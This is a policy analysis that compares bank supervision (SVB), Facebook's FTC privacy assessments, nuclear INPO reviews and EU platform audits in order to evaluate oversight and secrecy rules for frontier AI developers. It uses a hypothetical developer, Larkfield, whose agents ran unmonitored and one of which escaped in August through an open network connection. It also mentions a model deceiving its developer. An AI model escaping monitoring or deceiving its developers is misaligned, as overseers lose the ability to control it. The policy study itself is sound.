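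By then interest rates were rising fast. When SVB's own models gave bad results, its managers changed the models' assumptions rather than the bank's bond holdings. The bank had also dropped its protection against rising rates, and it went most of the year without a chief risk officer. In July 2022 an internal test showed that SVB lacked the cash reserve the rules required. Supervisors took no action, apparently because they accepted the managers' argument that the shortfall was only "operational".

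In November supervisors concluded that SVB's simulations of interest-rate risk were unreliable, but Smith and colleagues report that the supervisors did not class the problem as urgent. A Federal Reserve memo of 1 December warned of trouble if SVB had to sell its bonds to pay depositors. Customers had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year. Supervisory staff had been preparing a memorandum of understanding, the second of the six steps, since the August downgrade, but according to the GAO they had not finished it when the bank failed.

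By the end of 2022, SVB had 31 open findings out of the 54 that the Federal Reserve had issued since 2019. That was about three times as many as similar banks had, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*.

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's regulator closed it that morning, 205 days after the downgrade. The failure cost about $16 billion, according to PYMNTS's *SVB’s Collapse Cost $16 Billion, and Fed’s Watchdog Wants to Know Why*.

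### Why the findings did not work

The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed Silicon Valley Bank's failure first on its managers and directors. It also admitted that its own supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. Congress had relaxed the rules for medium-sized banks in 2018, after lobbying by the bank's chief executive and others. The Federal Reserve said its response to that law had lowered standards and encouraged "a less assertive supervisory approach", as Baker City Herald's *Federal Reserve Takes the Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure* (2023) reported.

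Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors had enough power but acted like management consultants instead of examining basic risks. The institute's members would gain from lighter supervision, but the records largely support him. According to PwC's *Reimagining the bank examination process* (2025), Federal Reserve staff spent more than 20,000 hours on SVB in 2022, equivalent to about 11 people working full time. Tarullo found that they concentrated on SVB's procedures for managing liquidity and paid much less attention to whether it had enough cash.

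He thinks this follows from how supervisors work. Agency leaders cannot see most of what an examiner does, so they give her a list of priorities. Neglecting a listed item will get her into trouble quickly, whereas an unlisted danger may take years to cause a failure, if it ever does. She also avoids proposing tough orders that her superiors might reject, because a bank that hears of a rejection will take her less seriously. Agencies that want to be strict can make this worse by adding each new worry to the list.

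Rosengren and Comati place the mistake much earlier. Like Tarullo, Rosengren is criticising a system he helped to run, having led the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston until 2021. He and Comati argue that American supervisors act when a bank loses money, but should act when it takes the risk. By 2022 SVB had few good choices, since selling its bonds would have turned hidden losses into real ones. A few years earlier it could have bought shorter-term bonds and sought insured depositors at modest cost.

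*How US Bank Regulation Failed SVB and Its Supervisors* (Feldberg, Mott and Cetina, 2025) puts more of the blame on the rules. The argument is strong, because a capital rule that counted the losses on SVB's bonds would have shown the danger in a number that was hard to dispute.

These explanations are more compatible than the disagreements over them suggest. A better capital rule would have forced action in 2022, but only an examiner's judgement could have done so in 2019, when the bonds had not yet lost much value. Faster action alone would not have been enough, because SVB could have corrected the procedures criticised in several of the 31 findings and still kept every bond. Supervisors can also fail to act on a problem that has been detected. A Federal Reserve model in Washington had flagged a possible liquidity problem at SVB, but Tarullo could find no sign that anyone followed it up.

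The public sees examination reports mainly after a bank fails, which makes supervisors look worse than they are. Nobody knows how many other banks avoided failure because of a confidential finding.

### Fewer findings since 2025

Regulators appointed by President Trump concluded from SVB's failure that examiners should spend less time on procedures. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed narrowing the definition of an unsafe or unsound practice so that it would generally cover only practices likely to cause material financial harm. They proposed similar limits on examiners' findings. The Federal Reserve did not join the proposal but said it was following the same approach.

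In November 2025 the Federal Reserve also changed its ratings for large banks. A bank with satisfactory capital and liquidity can now count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are deficient. SVB's supervisors rated its capital and liquidity satisfactory until it failed, so under a rule like this it could have counted as well managed even if they had rated its governance and controls deficient. The Federal Reserve also planned to cut its supervision staff by 30 per cent. Since April 2026, examiners have needed specific approval to compare the same practice across several banks.

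Tarullo agrees that examiners sometimes insist on pointless procedures, but he calls the exclusive focus on material financial risks "badly misguided". Outsiders cannot tell whether the procedures examiners now skip include important ones, such as checking a bank's risk models. He calls this stealth deregulation because the written rules stay the same while supervisors enforce them less.

In March 2026 the three agencies proposed capital rules that would correct an actual cause of the failure by requiring more banks to count losses on some of their unsold bonds.

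PwC, a consultancy that advises banks, has proposed that healthy banks list their own problems and write their own plans for fixing them. Supervisors would check progress and keep their enforcement powers, but would no longer carry out the usual examinations. That would make bank supervision more like the American state AI laws.

The Supreme Court has also made supervisors more dependent on the White House. In June 2026 it ruled that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Tarullo expects the ruling to extend to the FDIC, but the Court treated the Federal Reserve as an exception. Presidents usually want more lending now and worry less about a bank failure years later.

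### The case for supervising AI developers

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Peter Wills for the research organisation GovAI, makes the main argument for bringing this system to AI. It defines supervision by two powers. Officials can get private information without first opening an investigation, for instance by sitting in on meetings and interviewing staff. They can also use their judgement about what to do with it, from giving informal advice to delaying a release or revoking a licence. Under the proposal, a statute would bar companies from training models above a certain size unless they accepted supervision.

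This would fill the largest gap in the state laws, which give officials no power to act on a danger unless a rule has been broken. An examiner working at Larkfield could have discovered the unmonitored agents in March and issued a finding that gave the company 30 days to install the software. If the research group had objected, she could have required it to keep its agents off the internet until it complied. She would not have needed a lawsuit, a new release or a broken promise. The agent could not then have reached the medical supplier in August.

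Wills adds that supervision suits a field where nobody yet knows which rules to write. Officials can start by learning, spread good safety practices from one developer to another, and tighten their demands if the risks turn out to be serious. He accepts that this gives civil servants a lot of power. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the article his essay is based on, he argues for supervision only where other regulation cannot do the job, the stakes justify the discretion, and supervision could work.

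Judging by SVB, the last condition is the hardest to meet. Bank supervisors can fall back on capital ratios, but AI supervisors would have no equivalent. A bank's capital and losses are both measured in dollars, so a rule can compare them. Nobody can quantify the safeguards a developer needs for a model with a given ability to hack. The compute shares and review rates in ARI's proposed quarterly filing are the closest equivalent, but a developer can change them by redefining what counts as an output. AI supervisors would therefore depend almost entirely on judgement, which is where SVB's supervisors did worst.

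Congress could still make some consequences automatic without measuring risk. For example, if a developer missed the deadline for fixing a serious finding, the law could bar it from giving new models internet access until the examiner closed the finding. Enforcement would then not depend on the examiner's superiors being willing to act each time. Bank law has no such rule, and SVB's failure suggests that it should. But examiners might issue fewer findings, or set generous deadlines, to avoid triggering the penalty.

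Expertise is also scarce. The Federal Reserve alone had about 3,700 supervisory staff in 2022, and the SVB team still lacked people who understood a bank growing that fast. Supervising AI developers would take far fewer people, since fifteen examiners at each of five developers makes 75. Even at Thomas's figure of $1 million a year each, they would cost $75 million, or 0.15 per cent of the sales of one developer with $50 billion a year. The limits on civil servants' pay are a bigger obstacle than the total cost. Wills hopes that the chance to make important decisions would attract people for less, which is plausible for some but perhaps not for all 75.

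Tarullo suggests that AI could help bank supervisors by searching reports and bank data for unusual patterns, and that examiners should have to record what they did about each warning. A regulator of AI developers could use a similar tool, but it should not depend on a model supplied by the company it is examining.

With only a few firms, a regulator can supervise each one closely but has little to compare it with. Rosengren and Comati could show that SVB's share of uninsured deposits was near the 99th percentile of regional banks. With five AI developers, the most unusual one may just have a different business. Examiners would also have only a handful of possible future employers in the field, and might supervise all of them.

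This makes capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee, a greater worry than in banking. Wills considers it a serious risk because developers pay so much more than governments. The banking evidence is somewhat reassuring, since Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that job prospects explained leniency, and Tarullo notes that banks have good reason to hire rigorous examiners. But an AI examiner might double or triple her salary by moving to a developer, so it would be sensible to require a waiting period before she could join one she had supervised.

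Discretion can also make supervision too harsh, and confidential findings could hide favouritism as easily as secret release reviews can. It would help if supervisors gave written reasons for their decisions and developers could appeal quickly to someone outside the examination team. Rotating examiners between developers would also help, because the banking study of alternating examiners shows how much two examiners' judgments of the same bank can differ. Wills also warns that supervisors might extend their work to less serious risks, and that their access to company secrets would attract spies.

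On balance, Wills has the stronger argument, because no other arrangement lets officials act on an unforeseen danger inside a company before it causes harm. But copying only bank examiners' access and private letters would reproduce the weakest part of bank supervision. Examiners also need deadlines with consequences for missing them, and superiors who will support an order before anything has gone wrong.

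### Opposite choices about secrecy

Banks publish reports on their financial condition but keep the examiner's judgement secret. Illinois will do nearly the reverse with AI developers. Their periodic risk summaries will be confidential, but a redacted version of the auditor's judgement will appear online.

Bank supervisors keep their verdicts secret partly to avoid causing bank runs. If a regulator announced that Mossgate's liquidity was poor, depositors might withdraw their money and cause the failure the regulator was trying to prevent. An AI developer may lose customers after a bad audit, but losing them does not make its model more dangerous. Illinois therefore has good reason to publish the verdict, provided the redactions protect details an attacker could use.

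The case for hiding the whole condition report is weaker. Call Reports consist mostly of standard totals that reveal little about any one customer or loan. A developer could publish how many agents it runs and how many it monitors without revealing how to evade the monitoring. Outsiders could then notice a gap between the two numbers, much as analysts noticed SVB's bond losses in its public accounts. But those analysts had no particular reason to take their concerns to regulators, and SVB's large depositors mostly ignored the losses until the final week.

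## Did confidential assessments work in privacy, nuclear power and online platforms?

Confidential assessments have the best record in nuclear power. American plants became much safer after an industry body began rating them in private, although the government tightened its own rules at the same time. The assessments failed badly in privacy, where an accounting firm approved Facebook's privacy controls for a period in which Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was harvesting users' data. The European Union's audits of online platforms are too recent to judge by their results, but auditors there have faulted the companies that pay them.

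### How Facebook's managers shaped their own assessment

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, accused Facebook in 2011 of deceiving users about their privacy. Under the order that settled the case in 2012, Facebook had to run a privacy programme and hire an outside assessor to examine it every two years for 20 years.

Hoofnagle (2016), in *Assessing the Federal Trade Commission's Privacy Assessments*, explains that consumer agencies use such reports to monitor companies because they generally lack the authority and political support to impose large enough fines. Fines would have to reach hundreds of millions of dollars to change how a dominant platform behaves. France, for example, fined Google €150,000 in 2014.

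Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC. The assessment then worked like this:

1. Facebook's managers described their privacy programme in nine assertions, supported by 61 controls, according to a letter from Facebook (2015) to the FTC.
2. PwC tested the controls by questioning staff, watching them work and inspecting documents.
3. PwC gave an opinion on whether the controls worked, judged against the programme that management had described.

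Auditors call this an attestation. *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) quotes a security expert who compares it to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. Gray, who once worked at the FTC, found that Google's assessments under a similar order covered seven points, such as whether Google had a written privacy programme and employees assigned to it. The assessor needed only some evidence that each existed. The public copy of Google's 2012 assessment was 22 pages long.

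Suppose Larkfield's managers assert that the company has a monitoring policy, a team responsible for it and annual training. An assessor could confirm all three without asking how many agents are running. Her report would then be accurate but omit the research cluster.

FTC staff did notice a gap in PwC's work. In June 2015 they asked whether PwC had checked how each acquisition had affected Facebook's privacy programme. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook passed it on to the FTC. PwC explained that acquired companies still operating independently were outside the assessment, except where they used Facebook's controls. FTC staff wrote in an email, later obtained by the privacy group EPIC (2018), that the report did not show "whether and how Facebook addressed the impact of acquisitions". They asked a similar question about the next assessment in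 2017. PwC replied in a short letter that Facebook's description of its process matched the one in the report.

The officials had read the reports closely enough to ask a good question, but they asked the company about its own assessor. Gray points out that they could have done more, because FTC orders let the agency demand the documents behind an assessment and make its own inquiries.

### What PwC concluded about the Cambridge Analytica period

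Cambridge Analytica illicitly collected Facebook data from 2014 to 2016, according to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*. An app gathered information about its users and their Facebook friends, eventually covering 87 million Facebook users. Facebook knew about the harvesting in 2015, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*.

PwC's 2017 report covered the two years to 11 February 2017. It concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. PwC based that opinion on the privacy program set out in "Management's Assertion", a statement by Facebook's own management.

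The wording helps explain how PwC could approve the controls. The FTC later alleged that Facebook generally did not screen app developers before giving them large amounts of data, and only required them to agree to its terms. An assessor who tests only whether such a control operates will pass it as long as developers agree to the terms, even if they then ignore them.

The 54-page public copy did not help outsiders spot the problem. So much had been removed that readers could not tell exactly what PwC had examined, according to the Daily Herald.

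### What led to the $5 billion penalty

Journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee exposed the harvesting in March 2018, and the FTC reopened its investigation that month. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by sharing data about users' friends even when those friends had chosen stricter privacy settings. It also alleged that Facebook had enforced its rules on app developers inconsistently, often depending on whether it profited from the developer.

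PwC changed its view while the FTC was investigating. In a report it gave Facebook on 6 June 2019, seven weeks before the settlement, PwC said it could not complete its assessment. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, PwC would have concluded that the controls were not effective enough if it had completed the assessment. PwC found that Facebook did not properly authorise developers and lacked an adequate procedure for handling misuse of data.

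PwC's later report was probably critical because the firm looked harder, or judged what it saw more strictly, once Congress and the FTC were watching. Some of Facebook's controls may also have got worse after 2017, but the FTC's allegations about developers went back years. The report came after the scandal, so it played no part in exposing it.

The penalty was far above what Hoofnagle thought necessary to change a platform's conduct. But it equalled only about 27 days of Facebook's revenue at the rate reported for the second quarter of 2019. Both Democratic commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it too weak.

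### What the later order changed

A court approved the replacement order in April 2020. Under the text published by the FTC, the assessor may not base any finding primarily on management's assertions and must sign a statement confirming this. The assessor must also list the documents, samples and interviews used and explain why they are sufficient. Facebook may not withhold material facts from the assessor.

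Facebook still picks the assessor, but an FTC official and a committee of independent directors must both approve the choice. The assessor meets the committee every quarter, partly without managers present. She must give the FTC her papers within ten days of a request, and cannot withhold them as confidential or as trade secrets. An Illinois auditor of AI developers will have no such duty.

The order also requires the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify compliance every quarter, and he faces personal penalties if he knowingly certifies something false. But he may rely on certifications from his staff, so the manager who knows about a problem still has to put it in writing.

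The new assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, was more critical than PwC had been in 2017. In its first report, covering the six months to April 2021, Protiviti found that Facebook's privacy programme was appropriately comprehensive but had significant "gaps and weaknesses" (Swift, 2021, *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*). Facebook (now Meta) sent the report to the FTC on 1 July 2021.

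In May 2023 the FTC used those findings to propose a stricter order. One proposed term would have barred Meta from launching a new or modified product unless the assessor, a private firm, confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. The commentary *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023) complained that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches".

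Meta (2024) replied that it had addressed all the 2021 findings and that the 2023 assessment supported its programme. The American Action Forum, a think tank, also criticised the FTC for relying on the first in a series of reports due every two years. That objection is reasonable, since a company that fixes what its assessor found should get some credit. Outsiders cannot tell how much Meta fixed, because the FTC's public findings are mostly blank pages.

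Meta also went to court to argue that the FTC could not reopen the settlement. In April 2026 the government was still asking a judge to let the FTC proceed, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026). That was almost five years after the FTC received the Protiviti report. A better assessment had given officials better evidence, but they still could not act on it quickly.

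In June 2020 a Facebook engineer discovered the most specific failure in those public findings, a coding error that let apps keep receiving information about people who had not used them for 90 days. Facebook had promised to cut off that access. It notified the FTC 13 days after the discovery. The FTC then listed the error among its 2023 allegations, so other companies could reasonably conclude that admitting a mistake is risky.

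### Nuclear power

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and all of them joined.

About every two years, an INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team, which includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, watches operators in the control room, follows maintenance crews and questions managers. A visiting engineer who has run the same kind of pump can see when a crew skips a step. INPO then sends the plant's owner a confidential report and a rating from 1 (best) to 5.

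Because INPO cannot fine or close a plant, much of its influence comes from peer pressure among chief executives. At a yearly meeting, INPO's president shows them how each company's plants are rated. Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), found that executives dreaded getting a low grade in front of people they had known for years.

Those people also had a financial reason to care. Another serious accident could turn the public against every plant, and federal law makes all reactor owners share the cost of large claims after an accident at any reactor. An owner's share can exceed $100 million for each reactor it owns. A chief executive whose own plant is well run can therefore lose money because of a badly run plant elsewhere.

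Insurance also puts more routine pressure on plants. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company owned by the plants' operators, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A poor rating costs the plant money without anyone having to prove a violation. Leaving INPO would be worse, because the operator would no longer qualify for this insurance. Federal rules require a large reactor to carry about $1 billion in property insurance, and few other insurers could provide it.

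The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a public regulator with its own inspectors at every plant, backs up this system. Its staff can read INPO's evaluations at the plant but do not usually take copies, and a federal appeals court has let the NRC withhold from the public material that INPO provides voluntarily. The NRC publishes its own inspection findings and can shut down a reactor. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in sales each day it is shut down.

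The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depends on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives left soon afterwards. INPO's private criticism had much more effect once the plant was closed and losing money every day.

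Private and public oversight can also fail together. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time. The owner later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the lid's condition.

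### Why INPO cannot take all the credit

By INPO's count, the typical American reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to zero by 2010. An automatic shutdown usually means that something has gone wrong, so the decline suggests better maintenance and operation. Over the same period, plants went from producing about 60 per cent of their maximum output to about 90 per cent. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

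INPO probably contributed to this, but nobody can say how much. After 1979 the NRC also ordered changes to equipment, training and emergency plans, and put more inspectors in plants. Owners closed some troubled reactors. Companies that ran several reactors bought others, and many plants began selling power in competitive markets, where each day offline cost them more. Davis and Wolfram (2012) estimated that deregulation and consolidation together raised plants' operating performance by about 10 per cent.

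The bank studies could compare districts with more and less supervision, but every American nuclear plant joined INPO within months, which left no similar plants outside it for comparison. Researchers can only compare plants before and after they joined, and almost everything else changed over that period too.

### Europe's audits of online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search, to pay for a yearly independent audit. Auditors check whether each company complies with the act's main duties, which include assessing and reducing risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children.

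The platform chooses its auditor, but the auditor must not have sold it related non-audit services in the previous 12 months and cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row. The full report goes to the European Commission and a national regulator. The platform must publish a version without confidential material within three months of receiving the report. If it cuts anything, it has to give the regulators its reasons, and the regulators, unlike officials in Illinois, can compare the public version with the original.

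The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Negative opinions were therefore common in the first two rounds, which platforms published in late 2024 and late 2025, even when the auditor found that a platform met most of its duties. A platform that broke one minor rule on advertising labels could get the same overall opinion as one that ignored risks to children, so only the separate conclusions are useful for comparing platforms.

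Still, Facebook's assessor did not say anything so critical until 2019. In Europe, accounting firms have told large clients that they broke the law, in reports that the Commission reads in full. The rule that one failure decides the overall opinion probably helps, because it leaves auditors less room to soften their verdict.

The main criticism of the method is similar to Gray's. The act does not say exactly what counts as a diligent risk assessment, so the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks for judging its compliance. The auditor can comment on those benchmarks but often has no agreed standard to replace them with. For the broadest duties, an auditor may check only that the platform followed a sensible process, without testing whether its recommendation system shows children harmful material less often. Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission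 was already investigating, where their evidence might have mattered most.

After a negative opinion, the platform has one month to report how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. The Commission can separately fine it up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaking the act.

The Commission issued its first fine under the act in December 2025, charging the social network X €120 million over misleading account verification, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The audits cannot have started that case, because the Commission opened it in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audits were due.

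A platform's own risk report played a clearer part in the case against the shopping site Temu. In July 2025 the Commission said in preliminary findings that Temu had relied on general industry information instead of details about its own marketplace. Officials could check the report against products they had bought from the site as mystery shoppers, which showed that customers were very likely to come across illegal ones.

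### What the cases have in common

| | Facebook, 2012 order | INPO | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | Replaced in 2020 | Active, private scheme | In force |
| Who wrote the report | Accounting firm chosen by Facebook | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | Auditor chosen by the platform |
| Who read it in full | Facebook and the FTC | Plant owner; NRC staff can read it on site | Platform, Commission and national regulator |
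| What was secret | Most details of the tests | Report and rating | Confidential passages |
| What followed a bad finding | Nothing automatic | Pressure from peers, higher premiums | Written response within a month; possible fine |
| What happened | Favourable report during the Cambridge Analytica period | Large safety gains with several causes | Many negative opinions; effect on conduct unclear |

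Companies changed their conduct most clearly when a bad assessment became expensive. Peach Bottom's owner replaced its leaders while the plant was shut, and Facebook rebuilt its privacy programme after a $5 billion penalty. INPO's link to insurance imposes smaller but more frequent costs, since a plant with a poor rating can pay more for insurance long before an accident.

The more useful assessors also looked at the work itself. INPO's teams watch people operate a reactor, and Protiviti had to gather its own evidence. PwC's 2017 opinion, by contrast, started from management's description of the programme.

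However, three cases are very weak evidence for a general rule. Even if confidential assessments had no effect and each industry had a 50 per cent chance of improving for other reasons, at least one of the three would improve 87.5 per cent of the time. These cases are also well known partly because of how they turned out. Facebook's assessments became famous when they failed, but a privacy assessment that led a company to delete some data would have attracted no attention.

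Nuclear power may also be a poor guide to how AI developers would treat one another. In the 1980s most American nuclear operators had local monopolies, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers to each other. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, engineers and investors. If Larkfield's chief executive saw a rival's poor safety rating at a private meeting, she might press the rival to improve, but she might also tell her sales team to use the rating to win over the rival's customers.

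## What does the public learn, and what stays secret?

The American state laws keep developers' condition reports and incident reports from the public, except for anonymous totals that California will start producing in 2027. Illinois will also make developers publish redacted audits. The EU's AI Office receives more than any state does, but the public gets at most a summary that the developer has edited. Secrecy keeps useful details from attackers, but it prevents outsiders from seeing whether officials act on what they read. The best evidence on that problem comes from American banking, where regulators acted sooner and more often once they had to publish their orders.

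### Three facts in Larkfield's files

Suppose Larkfield's files contain three facts about its research cluster. A fifth of the company's agents ran there unmonitored for nine months. The manager left the monitoring software off because it slowed experiments by a tenth. The agent that escaped in August used a network connection that is still open.

The California and New York laws allow the same redactions as the Illinois law, for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. Larkfield could therefore redact the open connection. It would struggle to justify redacting the other two facts, because none of the laws allows redactions to avoid embarrassment.

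But these rules apply only to documents that a developer must publish. In California and New York, those are the safety framework and the transparency reports on new models, and neither would normally mention the cluster. Most of what stays secret in those states was never in a public document.

None of the three laws requires an official to compare a redacted document with the original. A developer that redacts too much may be publishing a document that doesn't comply and could be penalized, but the attorney general would first have to suspect a problem. The laws require Larkfield to keep the original text for five years but don't expressly give the attorney general a right to read it.

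The New York State Senate's bill *S. 10373* (2026), introduced in May, would fill this gap. A third-party verifier would check each year whether a developer's redactions were lawful and whether its statements to the public and officials contradicted the verifier's findings. The state could inspect the full report on request. The verifier, rather than the developer, would publish the summary, so Larkfield could not choose which findings to put first.

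| Who might learn of the unmonitored agents | California (in force) | New York (from 1 January 2027) | Illinois (audits from 2028) | EU Code of Practice (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor | No audit required | No audit required | Yes, from company records | No audit; evaluators test the model |
| Regulator | If Larkfield's summary mentions them | If Larkfield's summary mentions them | From the summary or the redacted audit | From the Model Report or on request |
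| Other agencies | No clear power to share the summary | If the office shares the summary | Attorney general gets the redacted audit | Authorities applying the AI Act, in confidence |
| Legislators | Not from the annual report | Possibly from the annual report | From the redacted audit | Only what the public sees |
| Public | No | Not from any required document | From the redacted audit | From a published summary, if there is one |

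### Public records and annual totals

Anyone can normally request a state agency's records. All three AI laws exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from such requests, and Illinois's law also exempts full audit reports and auditors' working papers that the state receives. None of the exemptions has an end date.

Under California's constitution, any law limiting public access to records must state the reason. The reason given in SB 53 is that these reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is a good reason to withhold an incident report during an attack, but a poor one for withholding a two-sentence summary that describes the risks as low.

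Two of the exemptions appear to contain drafting mistakes. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421, but developers file them under section 1422. The Illinois law exempts whistleblowers' reports made under section 30, but its whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court would probably read both exemptions as the legislatures intended, but a newspaper could argue that they don't cover these reports, and a company might consider that risk when deciding how frankly to write.

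New York and Illinois must each publish a list of the large developers that have registered. The lists must leave out contact details, but neither law expressly exempts the rest of a developer's disclosure statement from public disclosure. A journalist might therefore be able to get the names of the developer's main owners, unless a general exemption applied.

The states will also report annually on what they have received. No such report was due by December 2026.

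- California's Office of Emergency Services starts in January 2027, with anonymous totals of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general reports separately on whistleblowers.
- New York's office starts in January 2028. Its report goes to the governor and to eight legislators, four of them from the minority party's leadership or the senior minority seats on two committees.
- The Illinois agency must send its first report to the governor and the General Assembly by January 2029.

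Because there are only a handful of developers, anonymous totals have to be very vague. If California reported one incident in which a model deceived its developer during internal use, readers might guess the company. The office might therefore publish little more than a count. Larkfield's August incident might not even be counted, because nobody was hurt and it probably falls outside the legal definition.

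New York has the most room to improve. Its office may consider further publication requirements, including for information about past critical safety incidents. For example, it could require developers to publish the cause of an incident once they have fixed the problem.

### What the EU keeps confidential

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the act to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations, audits and security interests. Officials may ask only for data they strictly need, and they must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion leaves less for a thief to steal but could destroy evidence of what officials knew. The article allows disclosures that EU trade-secrets law protects, such as when an employee exposes wrongdoing in the public interest.

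A journalist can ask the Commission for a Model Report under the EU's general rules on access to documents. The Commission must refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The exemptions in the American state AI laws don't include this balancing test.

Under the Code of Practice, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A Model Report's summary describes the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms. Signatories may remove commercially sensitive information and anything whose publication would weaken their safeguards. They need not publish a summary for a model that counts as about as safe as an existing one, or safer.

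The company first decides what is "necessary", and the word gives it wide discretion. Larkfield might publish one paragraph on hacking and argue that publishing more would help attackers. The AI Office could at least compare that paragraph with the full report.

### Two court cases on company secrets

The Freedom of Information Act covers records held by federal agencies. Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and "confidential" commercial or financial information that it obtained from a company. The act does not define "confidential", so the courts have had to define it.

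From 1974, the main test was whether releasing the information would probably make similar information harder for the government to get in future, or substantially harm the company's competitive position. Embarrassment did not count as competitive harm, so a company might have lost if it had argued that its admission of breaking a safety promise should stay secret.

*Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992) created an easier test for withholding information that a company provides voluntarily. A campaign group wanted reports on safety problems at nuclear plants, which INPO had given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission keep them private. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the commission, seven to four, and held that information provided voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public.

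The group objected that the commission could have demanded the reports, and that agencies and companies could now keep an arrangement voluntary to keep it secret. The court answered that the act does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that discloses most to the public. I think the group was right to worry, because federal oversight of frontier models is still mostly voluntary, and the test results that developers share with the government closely match the kind of information the 1992 ruling protects.

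In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much each shop took in food stamps. The Supreme Court voted six to three to reject the rule that commercial information is confidential only if disclosing it would cause substantial competitive harm. It held that such information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is necessary.

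A compulsory AI report to a federal agency would now probably get much the same protection from disclosure as a voluntary one. If Larkfield had to tell the Commerce Department about its unmonitored agents, it would mainly need to show that it had kept this information private and that the department had promised to do the same. The department could limit this protection by announcing in advance that it would publish part of each report, since Larkfield could then hardly claim to have expected that part to stay private.

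A 2016 law further limits withholding by requiring an agency to reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that the interests Exemption 4 protects are the company's commercial and financial ones. This restores some of the older test, though a developer could argue that bad publicity would drive away customers.

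Because of the emphasis on custom, a developer that has never published a risk report can more easily keep one secret than a competitor that publishes them regularly. Congress could settle these questions by writing its own rule. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would exempt audit documents from disclosure altogether.

### Secrecy protects the regulator too

The usual arguments for keeping audit reports secret are that companies write more frankly in private and that publication would help attackers and competitors. These arguments don't justify hiding what the regulator did.

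Suppose Larkfield had truthfully reported to California in its June summary that a fifth of its agents were unmonitored, and nobody at the Office of Emergency Services had read the summary. When the agent escaped in August, nobody outside the office and the company could have discovered that the state had received a warning two months earlier, because the summary is secret.

Publicity might not improve a regulator, though. In *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*, Kleymenova and Tomy (2019) suggest that officials whose actions are visible may become stricter to show that they are competent, but may also avoid controversial cases or leave more of the monitoring to investors.

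American bank regulators have issued formal enforcement orders since 1966, but at first they did not have to publish them. In 1985 the FDIC proposed publishing the orders, and banks warned that this would cause runs. Only 57 of the 768 letters the FDIC received supported the proposal. In August 1989, after hundreds of savings banks had failed, Congress required regulators to publish the orders.

To find orders that had been secret before the change, Kleymenova and Tomy used the public notices that regulators issued when they lifted an old order after 1989. Each notice named the bank and gave the order's original date. This method misses orders that ended earlier, such as one that ran from 1987 to 1988. Banks typically took two to four years to satisfy an order, so the 2019 draft went back only four years before the change. For a later draft, Kleymenova and Tomy also collected some orders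 from 1983 and 1984 in the National Archives, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Tomy works.

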